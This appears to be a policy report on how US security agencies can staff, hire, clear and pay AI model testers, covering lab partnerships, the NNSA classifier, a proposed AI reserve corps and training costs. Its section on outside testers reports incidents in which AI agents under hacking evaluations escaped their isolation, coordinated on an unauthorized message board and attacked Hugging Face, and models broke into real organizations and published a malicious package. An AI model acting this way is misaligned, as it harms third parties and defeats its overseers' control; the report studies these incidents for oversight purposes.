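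The laboratories have begun to fill this gap by working with AI companies. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, and Congress provided $150 million through 2026 for the laboratories to build AI models with industry, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*. The article, by a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, supports these partnerships but warns that they give foreign spies more ways in. Nuclear weapons systems sit on isolated networks, but much of the surrounding research doesn't, so a hacker looking for a company's model weights could end up close to nuclear work. American officials might then mistake commercial theft for reconnaissance of the nuclear arsenal and retaliate more strongly than they otherwise would.

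CSIS also expects spies to go after the partner with the weakest defenses. Chinese hackers have already used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to collect sensitive data from other targets. The danger is plausible, though the article cites no break-in through a laboratory's AI partnership. An agency that gives a laboratory secret test tasks should still find out which machines will hold them and whether any AI company's employees can log in.

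### A nuclear test that needed secrets

In the best-known case of a company needing the government's knowledge, Anthropic wanted to detect people using Claude to help build a nuclear weapon without blocking students, doctors and engineers who ask about nuclear physics. It could not easily distinguish the two groups itself, because the people who know which details would help a bomb maker have access to secrets that the law forbids them to share.

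The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, began testing Claude in a secure setting in 2024. Its experts then listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from a harmless one. Anthropic's engineers turned the list into a classifier, a program that flags worrying conversations. They tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts, some dangerous and some harmless.

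Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the classifier was right about 96 percent of the time. It caught about 95 percent of the dangerous prompts and raised no false alarms. These are Anthropic's own figures from a small test, and they are little evidence of how often the classifier would raise false alarms in ordinary use. If a test includes 100 harmless prompts and the classifier flags none, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

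Even a much lower rate would matter, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics is harmless. Suppose a company sees a million harmless conversations on the subject and ten dangerous ones. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest would produce about

0.95 × 10 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 ≈ 1,010

flags, fewer than 1 percent of them real. Anthropic did find that its classifier flagged some harmless conversations in real use, including discussions of events in the Middle East. A second look at each flagged conversation can remove many such errors, but someone has to design and pay for it.

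The NNSA and Anthropic each supplied expertise the other lacked, so the NNSA did not have to train a frontier model and Anthropic's engineers did not have to learn how to design a bomb. But the weapons experts needed to understand what sort of description a classifier can use, which is close to a tester's skill. Other agencies could copy this method where they can reduce a secret to a list of warning signs. It would work less well for testing whether a model reads intercepted messages correctly, because the test itself would consist of secret material.

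### Hiring people who test for a living

METR and Redwood Research are California non-profits that specialize in frontier models. METR measures what models can do, and Redwood studies how to keep control of models that might work against their developers. Both helped investigate the most serious known accident in AI testing.

On July 11, 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test began breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their reports on August 26. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's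 scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

An agency would want this kind of finding after an accident of its own. Knowing why agents attacked helps investigators work out which other systems the agents might have tried to attack and how to change the test. But Hugging Face could see only its own side of the break-in, so METR must have depended on OpenAI for the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which protects it from financial pressure, but it still needs the companies' permission to see their records.

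The reports came out 37 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. That is reasonably quick for an investigation of this size, but far too slow for an official who has to decide on the first morning whether to disconnect a network. METR may have told OpenAI some of its findings earlier. An agency could also get findings early if it agreed on access to the records and regular briefings before an incident.

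Hiring a specialist doesn't guarantee a safe test. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during hacking evaluations the company ran with Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers. The badly configured tests dated back to April. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that then ran on 15 systems.

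Anthropic and Irregular both knew the subject well, but their tests still left the model a way to reach real companies' systems. So a client with its own experts still needs someone to examine the contractor's set-up before the test begins. One simple check is to log in to the test machine and try to contact an internet server that the client controls. If the message arrives, the isolation has failed. The client also needs to know who can stop a run, who watches it at night and who will warn the victim if the model reaches a real target.

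Reading a few of the records afterwards is a poor substitute. Suppose a model reached the outside world in 3 of 1,000 runs, and the client reads the records of 100 runs chosen at random. The chance that these include at least one of the three is only about

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 percent.

A program that searches the network records of all 1,000 runs for outside addresses would probably find all three. A client who has run such tests knows to ask for these records, but one who hasn't may receive only a summary and never learn that the records exist.

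Federal rules already require agencies to have some in-house expertise. Contractors may advise officials but may not make decisions that belong to the government. LawAI and IAPS point out that when contractors do work close to such decisions, the agency must have enough employees with the right expertise to evaluate the results and come up with alternatives. The agency also has to supervise any contractor that judges another contractor's performance, such as a firm hired to check another firm's tests.

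An agency can bring in testers quickly if it has prepared contracts in advance. LawAI and IAPS recommend making agreements with several suppliers without fixing the amount or timing of work. Under such an agreement, an agency can usually order a job within weeks, or at most one to two months. Setting up the agreement takes several months or more, and choosing a supplier under the ordinary rules can take up to two years. Officials can also redirect some existing contracts or use an emergency exception. However, a contractor first brought in during a crisis will still need time to learn the agency's systems.

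### Advisers who explain AI but don't build it

Many organizations in Washington explain AI to officials, and new ones keep appearing. The Frontier Security Institute opened on June 2, 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). It is part of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. The institute aims to be a "translation layer" between AI companies and the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, Congress and allied institutions. Its early subjects include how to secure advanced models and how national security staff test them.

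The institute's leaders know the customers well. Its director, Isaac Harris, spent 23 years in the Navy and advised the Secretary of Defense on China and technology security. Its chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, was acting Secretary of Commerce, and its research director, Aaron Frank, is a computational social scientist who worked at RAND. None of their biographies includes experience training or testing frontier models. CAIS's new president, Devin Kim, has that background because he led work on tools for training xAI's Grok models. Whether the institute can judge a model will depend partly on how much of its parent's technical staff it can use.

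People with policy experience can do several jobs that engineers often do badly, such as helping an agency decide what it wants from a model, writing a clear request to a company, or running an exercise in which officials practice switching off a failing system. They may also notice that two offices are buying the same thing. Much of this work depends more on knowing how the Pentagon makes decisions than on having trained a model.

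People who neither train nor test models can help an agency use testers, but they can't take over the testers' job of diagnosing a model. Suppose a contractor reports that a model failed to break into a test network in all 50 attempts. A good policy analyst will ask whether the company had removed the safeguards. A tester will open the records and may find that in 40 of the attempts the model chose a sensible attack but its scanning tool stopped responding. The analyst can learn that tools sometimes fail, but she will have trouble recognizing a failure if she has never worked with such a tool.

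An organization's label is a poor guide to which kind of help it will give an agency. RAND is often called a think tank, but it has also run experiments, including one in which teams planned mock biological attacks with and without a chatbot. The agency should ask to see an organization's recent tests and meet the people who ran them.

An agency should also ask who funds its outside advisers. CAIS's announcement doesn't name the new institute's funders. CAIS has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. RAND gets most of its money from the government but has also taken large grants from Open Philanthropy. CNAS and CSIS accept money from defense contractors and technology companies, among others. Donors don't necessarily decide what an adviser writes, but an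 official who can't check the advice can judge it by little except the adviser's reputation and finances.

### A plan for calling up experts

LawAI and IAPS started from the observation that most people who could help in an AI emergency work outside the government. They interviewed current and former officials and outside AI security experts, and added public information about where such people work. They also asked specialists to suggest possible crises, then chose those that could plausibly happen within two to five years, that would be the federal government's responsibility, and in which AI experts could make a substantial difference.

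They then sorted the experts into eight categories. The second column gives typical tasks.

| Category | Work in a crisis |
|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Find out why a model behaves as it does and how to control it |
| Evaluation and red-teaming | Test what the model can do and where its defenses fail |
| Interactions among several models | Work out whether models are making each other's errors worse |
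| Engineering and hardware | Alter a system, return it to an earlier version or shut it down |
| Defense against attackers | Protect the weights and remove hidden triggers |
| Security of applications | Stop jailbreaks and hijacked inputs |
| Data integrity and forensics | Trace contaminated or sensitive data |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Compare a model's protections with official standards |

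Different crises require very different mixes of these experts. In one of the scenarios, hackers steal the weights of a model that is good at biological design, and the government mainly needs experts from two of the eight categories. In another, a foreign state has hidden a trigger in the AI system that defends the power grid. Operators can't trust the system, but switching it off would leave the grid exposed during a war. Responding to this crisis requires experts from six categories.

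The scenarios are invented, and one applies only to systems that keep training while in use. In it, a military warning system becomes unreliable because its weights change as it learns from new data. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude does not keep training in this way. The map of experts is also incomplete. LawAI and IAPS call their picture of the private sector a best guess, and they left out foreign nationals because most classified work requires citizenship. Many of the best AI researchers in the United States are foreigners, so agencies cannot use them for most classified work.

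The main proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. The government would choose reservists by skill and arrange their clearances in advance. They would keep their usual jobs, with protection similar to that of military reservists, and could serve up to 130 days a year as special government employees, a status with looser rules on financial conflicts. They would practice together perhaps twice a year, possibly around AI conferences that many would attend anyway.

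LawAI and IAPS considered four homes for the corps. The White House has prestige but little capacity to run operations, and a new president might drop the program. The Energy Department has the most scientists but does not specialize in emergencies. Homeland Security specializes in emergencies, but several researchers at AI companies said they would be less willing to join a program it sponsored. NIST has CAISI's expertise, but CAISI already has more work than its small staff can easily handle.

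### Does the reserve exist yet?

President Trump adopted the general idea, in much less detail, in his June memorandum, NSPM-11. According to the White House, he asked the Office of Personnel Management to work on an AI National Security Strategic Reserve in coordination with the Secretary of Homeland Security. If the researchers' answers were typical, that department's involvement could make recruiting harder. The memorandum leaves open how large the reserve should be, what its members would earn and who could call them up.

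The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described the plan as "establishing" a reserve of top experts, but the memorandum only required officials to begin efforts by October 3. By early December there was no public sign that the reserve had members, a program office or a budget, though OPM may have done planning it has not announced. For now, an agency should not count on the reserve in an emergency.

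Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the concept of a digital reserve "novel and untested" and predicts problems with clearances, intellectual property and pay. The concept is certainly untested, but the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, called for a National Reserve Digital Corps in 2021, as The Well News' *NSCAI Urges Creation of US Digital Service Academy, Digital Reserve Corps* reported. The government was still starting work on such a reserve five years later, which suggests that creating one is harder than agreeing on the idea.

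The Tech Force is much further along, but it is a hiring program, not a reserve. About 500 engineers had joined by mid-November, according to *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026). The original plan was for a first group of 1,000, with most in place by the end of March, according to *US government launches 'Tech Force' to hire AI talent* (Duffy, 2025). Members serve for two years and work directly for one agency. The Pentagon also draws on the program for War Force, its own effort to recruit engineers, according to *DoD Creates Innovation Cell Focused On Long-Range Kill Chain Solutions* (Defense Daily).

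These people could become some of the staff who direct reservists. However, the Tech Force mostly recruits people early in their careers, and an agency can't tell from the total or the word "engineer" how many can test a frontier model. In March, Mahmood (2026) proposed in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that Congress fund the Tech Force and add a part-time Tech Force Reserve. He treats the two as complements, which seems right.

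### Could a reserve manage without permanent staff?

A reserve with no permanent staff would be cheap, and its members would bring up-to-date skills from the AI companies. If a crisis came only once every few years, an agency might reasonably question paying testers between crises. Many towns similarly rely on volunteer fire departments that have few or no full-time firefighters.

An AI emergency can be harder to recognize than a house fire. An agency may not know it has one until someone notices that a model's warnings have stopped matching other evidence. Before reservists arrive, that person has to save the records before the system overwrites them and decide which kind of expert to call. Unlike fire crews, who know roughly how a house is built, reservists may never have seen the agency's network or the classified data the model was reading.

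Former officials similarly warned LawAI and IAPS that civilian reserves are particularly prone to confusion over who is in charge, because members come from different institutions and have seldom worked together. The two institutes also note that temporary staff often struggle in leadership and project management roles, so permanent employees may have to learn these roles. The reserve they propose would need active management, since it would have its own office, run joint exercises and work alongside agency staff.

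The Pentagon might have trouble asking for the right help. *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites reports that the department cannot accurately identify which of its positions need AI skills. An office that doesn't know this will struggle to tell a reservist what expertise it lacks. The group welcomes the reserve but thinks policymakers still haven't gone far enough.

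Reservists may also be unavailable when the agency needs them, especially if the reserve draws heavily on a few AI companies and one of those companies caused the crisis. Suppose the agency needs three people who can trace the actions of an AI agent. The reserve has eight, and each has a 50 percent chance of being free that day. If their availability is independent, the chance of getting at least three is about 86 percent. Now suppose the AI agent came from a company that employs four of the eight. Those four may have to stand aside because of their financial interest, and their employer will want them for its own response. Without them, the chance falls to about 31 percent.

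Israel offers some evidence that reserves work well alongside a standing organization. In 2025 the New York Times reported that reservists who worked at companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta had helped build AI tools for Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, during the war in Gaza. They worked with serving soldiers, and the unit already had the data and a use for the results. Conscription also gives Israel many engineers who know military life, an advantage an American agency can't easily copy.

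The permanent staff can be small. An agency needs four people to keep one tester on call at all times, with each taking one week in four. They could make a first diagnosis, disconnect a system if necessary and have the records ready when the reservists arrived, though they would not repair every failure themselves. Between crises they could run the agency's ordinary tests.

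## Hiring and clearing a team: what it costs and how long it takes

Four testers can cover emergencies, but an agency that wants to test every new version of the models it uses may need a few dozen. It has to define their posts, find a legal way to hire them, set their pay and get them cleared. Then it has to give them work that makes them want to stay, and replace those who leave.

American agencies start from a weak position. Nearly 20,000 IT workers left the federal government between the start of the second Trump administration and June 2026, for a net loss of about 16,700, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026). The Pentagon lost more IT workers in 2025 than any other department.

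Some of the losses were in the offices most relevant here, including the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the department's adoption of AI. In August 2025, Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* reported that the office had lost two top architects and nearly 60 percent of its workers. It is unclear from the wording whether that figure covers the whole office or only the team modernizing Advana, the department's main data platform. Promised upgrades to Advana slipped repeatedly, though the Pentagon called claims of dysfunction "unfounded". DefenseScoop found in budget documents that the office had also abolished the post of chief technology officer.

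The government also lost independent testers. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's weapons-testing office cut from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, though staffing later partly recovered, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. CISA, which shares responsibility for the new hacking benchmark, dismissed members of its red teams, as Bhakta (2026) reported in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*. These red-team members were valuable because people who break into networks for a living are among the easiest to retrain as testers of an AI model's hacking ability.

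### Defining the posts

An advertisement for an "AI specialist" may attract people who have built chatbots but have never looked for a hidden fault in a model. The agency will do better to describe the work, such as building hacking tasks, running models on an isolated network and explaining why a run failed.

Many agencies have not yet identified which AI staff they have or which skills they need. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon put someone in charge of identifying its AI workforce and set a timetable. The recommendation was still open in October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. In 2025, a research group at the IRS, the tax agency, lost 63 people who had worked on AI at least part time. The IRS planned to use more AI but had not worked out which skills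 it needed, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*.

An approved post can also stay empty. In February 2026, the CDAO division in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the other seven while the office was restructuring, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

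Judging candidates is also difficult because hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge, as LawAI and IAPS point out. A manager could borrow a tester from CAISI or a national laboratory for a few days to set a practical exercise. Candidates might get the records of a failed test and an hour to work out whether the model or the set-up was at fault. CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* reported that AI agents were due to start giving Tech Force applicants standardized interviews in September. The practical exercise would probably reveal more than those interviews, which may save time with a large pool of applicants but still require someone who knows the subject to judge the answers.

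### Choosing a way to hire

Federal law gives agencies several ways to bypass the ordinary hiring process. LawAI and IAPS found the first three below the most promising for bringing in outside experts, but each has a serious gap.

| Route | What it allows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Borrowing staff from universities, non-profits and research centers, with shared costs | Excludes for-profit firms, and so the AI companies |
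| Expert or consultant appointment | Hiring people from companies | They may not do work that regular employees already do |
| Schedule A appointment | A wider range of work | No way to share the cost with another employer |
| Tech Force | Two-year hires from lists that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has already screened | Mostly people early in their careers, whom the agency must still bring on board and clear |

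Schedule A fits a permanent team best because people hired under it could do a tester's whole job. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act suits a university researcher who comes for a year or two. An agency could use Tech Force to hire junior staff if it already has someone senior to teach them.

Tech Force shows how long new hires can wait between an offer and their first day. In late May 2026 it had hired about 200 people, but only about ten had started. Its director hoped to have 300 to 500 in place by the end of the summer, according to FedScoop (2026). It reached about 500 only in mid-November, but OPM says it will meet its original goal. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) lists some of the obstacles, including lengthy onboarding and, in one official's view, the legal preference for veterans.

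Still, 500 is a lot for such a program. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year, and the last US Digital Corps group had 70 members, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. But 500 is only about 3 percent of the net loss of technology workers.

### What the agency may pay

Most federal professionals are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades of ten steps each. Its 2026 salary cap is $197,200. In Dallas, for example, the top three steps of the highest grade all pay that amount, according to the NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*. Without the cap, the top step there would pay about $209,000, only about $12,000 more. Abolishing the cap alone would therefore leave the whole scale low compared with what AI companies pay.

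An agency can pay somewhat more under other rules. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* lists maximum pay for senior-level and scientific posts as $228,000 in agencies with a certified appraisal system and $209,600 elsewhere. With special approval, a critical post can pay as much as a cabinet secretary's official rate, which is $253,100 in OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*. Congress has let a few bodies, such as the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, pay a handful of experts even more.

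AI companies pay far more than the government. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI advertised many research jobs at base salaries of roughly $300,000 to $500,000, plus company shares, and Meta reportedly offered a few top researchers tens of millions of dollars. Pay has probably risen since. A senior tester who moves to the government may therefore give up more than half her salary, as well as future shares.

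Britain's AISI has built a respected team on salaries that also look modest. The top of its 2025 range, £145,000, is about $190,000 at $1.30 to the pound, slightly below the American ceiling. British technology salaries are generally lower, so recruits may take a smaller pay cut in London than in San Francisco. Still, AISI's record suggests that an agency can hire good testers for $200,000 a year if the job is attractive in other ways.

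### Waiting for a clearance

A recruit who will see the most sensitive material needs a top secret clearance. She supplies information about herself, investigators check it, and an official decides whether to trust her with secrets. The government calls this last step adjudication.

Published averages differ because they cover different groups of people. In 2026, contractors waited an average of 243 days for a first top secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs. Starting the case took 20 days, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. Hiring more investigators would not by itself fix the delay, because adjudication accounts for more than half of it.

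The average clearance time across military, civilian and contractor cases was 205 days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*. This figure looks better partly because it leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) notes that it also includes many military recruits. Neither figure is a good forecast for an AI researcher with foreign friends and complicated investments. GAO has also judged the government's data on clearance times unreliable, according to *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*.

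Investigations have recently become faster. For the most sensitive class of posts, the time they take fell from 157 days to 60, measured on the fastest 90 percent of cases. But the number of pending investigations rose from about 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, and this backlog may slow investigations again. These figures come from the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)*.

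Agencies lose some potential hires because of the clearance process. Past drug use can disqualify people or put them off applying, and LawAI and IAPS think this particularly affects recruitment from Silicon Valley. Others take another job while they wait for clearance.

An agency can shorten the wait by hiring someone who already has a clearance. Transferring a clearance within the Pentagon takes about two days. An agency can also let a recruit start work after a preliminary check. The council estimates that about 80 percent of the people the government vets can start before the final decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data. A preliminary check doesn't give access to classified files, so the agency needs unclassified work for the recruit at first, such as testing open-weight models, which would be useful practice.

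### How many models the recruit will miss

The delay matters more in AI than in most fields because the models change quickly. Epoch AI, a research organization, ranks models on an index of overall capability. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the median time a model spent at the top of the index was seven weeks.

Even faster hiring procedures routinely take three to six months, or about 13 to 26 weeks, and the clearance then adds 205 to 243 days, or about 29 to 35 weeks. If the agency starts the clearance only after it has chosen the recruit, the number of leading models that come and go before she can do classified work is about

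(13 + 29) / 7 = 6 at best, and (26 + 35) / 7 ≈ 9 at worst.

| Recruit | Weeks until she can start | Leading models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a top secret clearance before starting | 42 to 61 | 6 to 9 |
| Starts unclassified work after a 45-day preliminary check | 19 to 32 | 3 to 5 |
| Already has a clearance that transfers in days | 13 to 26 | 2 to 4 |

The 45 days in the second row are the government's target for the end of fiscal 2028, so today's recruits may wait longer. Dividing by a median also gives only a rough count, since a few models that led for much longer would lower it. A new leader may be only slightly better than the old one, so nine changes of leader may include fewer than nine breakthroughs.

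A recruit who keeps working at an AI company until she is cleared may lose little knowledge during the wait. The delay hurts the agency most, because no one is doing the job for about a year. An agency that starts hiring in response to a crisis will usually get its testers well after the crisis has ended.

### What a team of 40 would cost

Federal pay rates are public, but most of a testing team's other costs are not, so the estimate below relies partly on assumptions, which an agency can replace with its own numbers. The estimate is for a team of 30 testers paid at the General Schedule ceiling and ten senior people paid at the top scientific rate.

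| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 30 people at $197,200 and 10 at $228,000 | $8.2 million |
| Benefits, management and training | 40 percent of pay | $3.3 million |
| Use of models in tests | 20 evaluations of 3,000 runs, at $100 a run | $6.0 million |
| Secure rooms and isolated computers | $60,000 a person | $2.4 million |
| Total | | $19.9 million |

This total is almost exactly the $20 million assumed in the earlier break-even example. The cost of a run is the most uncertain figure, because a short question costs pennies while an agent working for hours on a simulated network can cost far more than $100. At $500 a run, the total would rise to about $44 million. Free access from the companies for pre-release tests would reduce the total, and training models would be a separate and possibly much larger expense.

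The team would cost little compared with what the Pentagon spends on AI and data. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, and the team would cost about a fifth of that agreement's yearly ceiling. Booz Allen Hamilton's contract for Advana was worth $674 million over five years, or about $135 million a year, and the team would cost about 15 percent of that yearly amount. The department later planned to spend up to $15 billion over ten years on Advana and related AI tools, and the team would have added little more than 1 percent to that, but the department put the plan on hold in 2025.

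If Congress let the agency match the companies and pay all 40 people $500,000, the yearly total would rise by about $16.5 million, to $36 million, with overhead at the same rate. That is still small for a department that signs contracts of this size. The obstacle to paying testers well is mostly legal and political, since a tester would earn about twice as much as the Secretary of War.

### Can the government win this market?

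Many people think it is hopeless for national security agencies to try to hire frontier AI experts. AI companies offer more money, better computers, faster decisions and the newest models, and they hire in weeks. On this view, the government will get either beginners or people the companies didn't want, and anyone who turns out to be good will soon leave. A weak team could be worse than none, because officials may trust its results.

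One reply is that such people want more than money. Jennifer Anastasoff of the Tech Talent Project, a non-profit that recruits technologists for governments, says that about 11,000 technologists have expressed interest through her organization. Applications to the NobleReach Foundation's public service program rose from 250 for 20 places to 3,000 two rounds later. Both organizations promote government service and have an incentive to sound optimistic, and expressing interest doesn't commit anyone to taking a job. Still, it is hard to argue from these numbers that nobody will come. Most agencies would fail the practical test Anastasoff suggests, which is being able to hire an interested candidate within two months.

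Security agencies can also offer work that no company can. A tester at the NSA may learn how foreign spies operate, or help break into foreign networks, which would be a crime for anyone else. Some excellent people will accept much lower pay to do that work. But they usually can't publish it, and a researcher with no public work from the past three years may find it harder to get her next job.

Recruits give up less if they serve short tours. Kupor, OPM's director, calls the promise of a decades-long government career the "worst pitch I've ever heard" for people under 30. He asks them to come for two years and then, if they wish, return to industry with better prospects. A tester who gives up $250,000 a year would lose $500,000 over two years, which many senior researchers could afford. Conflict-of-interest rules may also require recruits to sell shares in AI companies, which they may find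 harder to accept than the lower salary.

The most convincing reply is that an agency needs very few people. Suppose 2,000 people in the United States can test frontier models well enough, half of them could get a clearance, and 5 percent of those would accept a two-year post. That gives

2,000 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 50 people.

If these guesses are right, 50 people are enough to staff one team of 40, but five agencies that each want such a team would need 200 people and compete for the same 50. The shortage of candidates is a weak objection to a small team at the NSA, but quite a strong one to a large team in every department. Most agencies would do better with a handful of testers who can draw on a shared institute.

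None of this helps if the agency wastes the people it hires. A recruit who spends her first six months waiting for an account or fixing colleagues' chatbots will tell her friends, who may then decide not to apply. Agencies can also lose good people over slow tools, and the official who needed four hours on government systems for what took 20 minutes at home is unlikely to be the only one with that problem. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, recommends placing technologists beside staff who know the agency's programs while keeping them in touch with technical peers. A tester in an intelligence agency could sit with the analysts who use a model and meet the other testers every week. She should also have a real model to test in her first month and a manager with the power to act on what she finds.

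### Replacing people before their knowledge goes stale

If 40 people each serve a two-year tour, the agency must replace 20 of them every year. If it starts looking for a successor only when someone leaves, the post will be empty for 42 to 61 weeks after each 104-week tour, and on average about 25 to 28 of the 40 posts will be filled. With four-year tours, that number rises to 31 to 33. But the agency knows from the start when a fixed tour will end, so it can begin recruiting a year before. It then needs permission and money for a few overlapping posts, which budget offices tend to dislike.

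The argument for turnover is that knowledge brought from AI companies goes out of date. Amy Gleason, who heads a White House unit that brings technologists into government for short assignments, says that after four years these people no longer have a private-sector perspective, though she was speaking of IT in general. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly an AI tester's knowledge goes out of date, and the rate probably varies widely by type of knowledge. Knowledge of a particular model's quirks may be useless within months, while familiarity with a company's training methods may last a year or two. Knowing how to tell whether a model failed because a tool was broken or because it lacked the ability should last much longer.

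A simple model shows what rotation can do. Suppose a given kind of knowledge has a half-life of *h* years, so that half of it is out of date after that time. Recruits arrive with fresh knowledge, learn nothing new about it in the agency, and leave after *T* years. If arrivals are spread evenly, the average share of the team's knowledge that is still current is

(1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*)) / ((*T*/*h*) × ln 2).

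If knowledge has a half-life of one year, the average share still current over a tour is about 54 percent for two-year tours and 34 percent for four-year tours. With a half-life of five years, it is 87 percent and 77 percent. Rotation therefore helps a lot with recent company know-how, which goes out of date quickly, and much less with skill in designing tests, which lasts longer.

Short tours also have a drawback. If a newcomer needs six months to learn the agency's networks and missions, that is a quarter of a two-year tour but only an eighth of a four-year one. A sensible team would have both permanent staff, to design the tests and remember what went wrong last time, and newcomers, to explain how the companies now work. The permanent staff would also learn more than the model assumes, because regularly testing new AI models would keep their knowledge current. Agencies should be wary of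 leaving all the teaching to industry, though, because trainees may later have to judge models made by the companies that taught them. OPM lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI among Tech Force's initial partners.

### Could AI agents do the work instead?

AI agents can now do much of a tester's daily work at least partly, including writing test programs, starting runs and reading records. This could save a lot of time. If an evaluation has 3,000 runs and each produces a record that takes half an hour to read, one person would need 1,500 hours, or most of a working year, to read them all. If an agent sorts the records and the tester reads only the most suspicious tenth, the reading takes about 150 hours.

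If agents let 25 people do the work of 40, the agency in the cost example would save about $5 million a year in pay, overhead and space, before the cost of the agents. It would also have 15 fewer people to find and clear, which may matter more than the money. But the agency might instead keep all 40 and run more tests. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, says his agency isn't replacing its staff with AI because it has more work than people to do it.

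But the best AI agents come from the companies whose models the agency wants to test. An agent may overlook faults it shares with a related model, since both learned from similar material. If the agent runs on the company's servers, secret test tasks may leave the agency. The company or the government could also cut off access, as happened with Mythos 5 in June, and the agency would lose the model it was testing and part of its testing team on the same day.

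Using agents from two companies reduces these risks, and running an open-weight model on the agency's own machines reduces them further, though such a model is less capable. The agency can also measure how much an agent misses, for example by hiding 50 known faults in a set of records and counting how many it reports. If it finds 45, the estimated catch rate is 90 percent, but with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 97 percent. A good tester has to invent realistic faults for this check and repeat it with each new version of the agent.

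An agency that uses AI agents to make up for staff it has lost may not have anyone to check the agents' work. In October an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). A security agency with too few testers would likewise have to choose between slowing down and accepting unchecked results.

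Agents therefore probably reduce the need for junior testers more than the need for senior ones. They may even make senior testers harder to replace, since people usually learn to recognize misleading test results by reading many records themselves. An agency should still have its newcomers read some of the records, even when agents would be faster.

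## Deciding whether to train models or only test them

An agency that has hired testers must still decide whether they should also train models. Training can mean adjusting a downloaded model over a weekend or building a frontier model from scratch, so it can cost anywhere from a few hundred dollars to more than a billion.

### Five rungs and what they cost

Agencies have five options, from least to most involved. In the first, employees prompt and test a company's model. In the second, they build software around it. British intelligence agencies, for example, use a program that finds reliable documents and feeds them to the model so that it invents fewer answers, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. The third option is to fine-tune an open-weight model, the fourth is to train a small model for research, and the fifth is to train a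 frontier model.

The estimates below assume that an employee costs $276,000 a year, which is the General Schedule pay ceiling plus 40 percent, and that an hour on a modern AI chip costs $3. An agency can replace both numbers with its own.

| Rung | People | Computing | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a company's model | 4 testers | Five evaluations at $300,000 each | $2.6 million |
| Building software around it | 6 engineers | Little beyond the supplier's fees | $1.7 million, plus the fees |
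| Fine-tuning open-weight models | 4 trainers | 64 chips all year | $2.8 million |
| Training small research models | 8 researchers | 20 runs of about 58,000 chip-hours | $5.7 million |
| Training a frontier model | Hundreds | About 350 million chip-hours for one run | More than $1 billion |

Fine-tuning takes little computation. At six operations per weight per token, fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. One chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 29 hours, for less than $100. Training by trial and error costs more because the model has to attempt each task many times.

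Memory is a bigger obstacle with the largest models. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes per weight, so a model with a trillion weights needs about 16 terabytes. Each chip in Lux, a new Energy Department supercomputer, holds 288 gigabytes, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. Training the model would therefore take at least 56 of these chips. Teams can often use far fewer if they keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of added ones.

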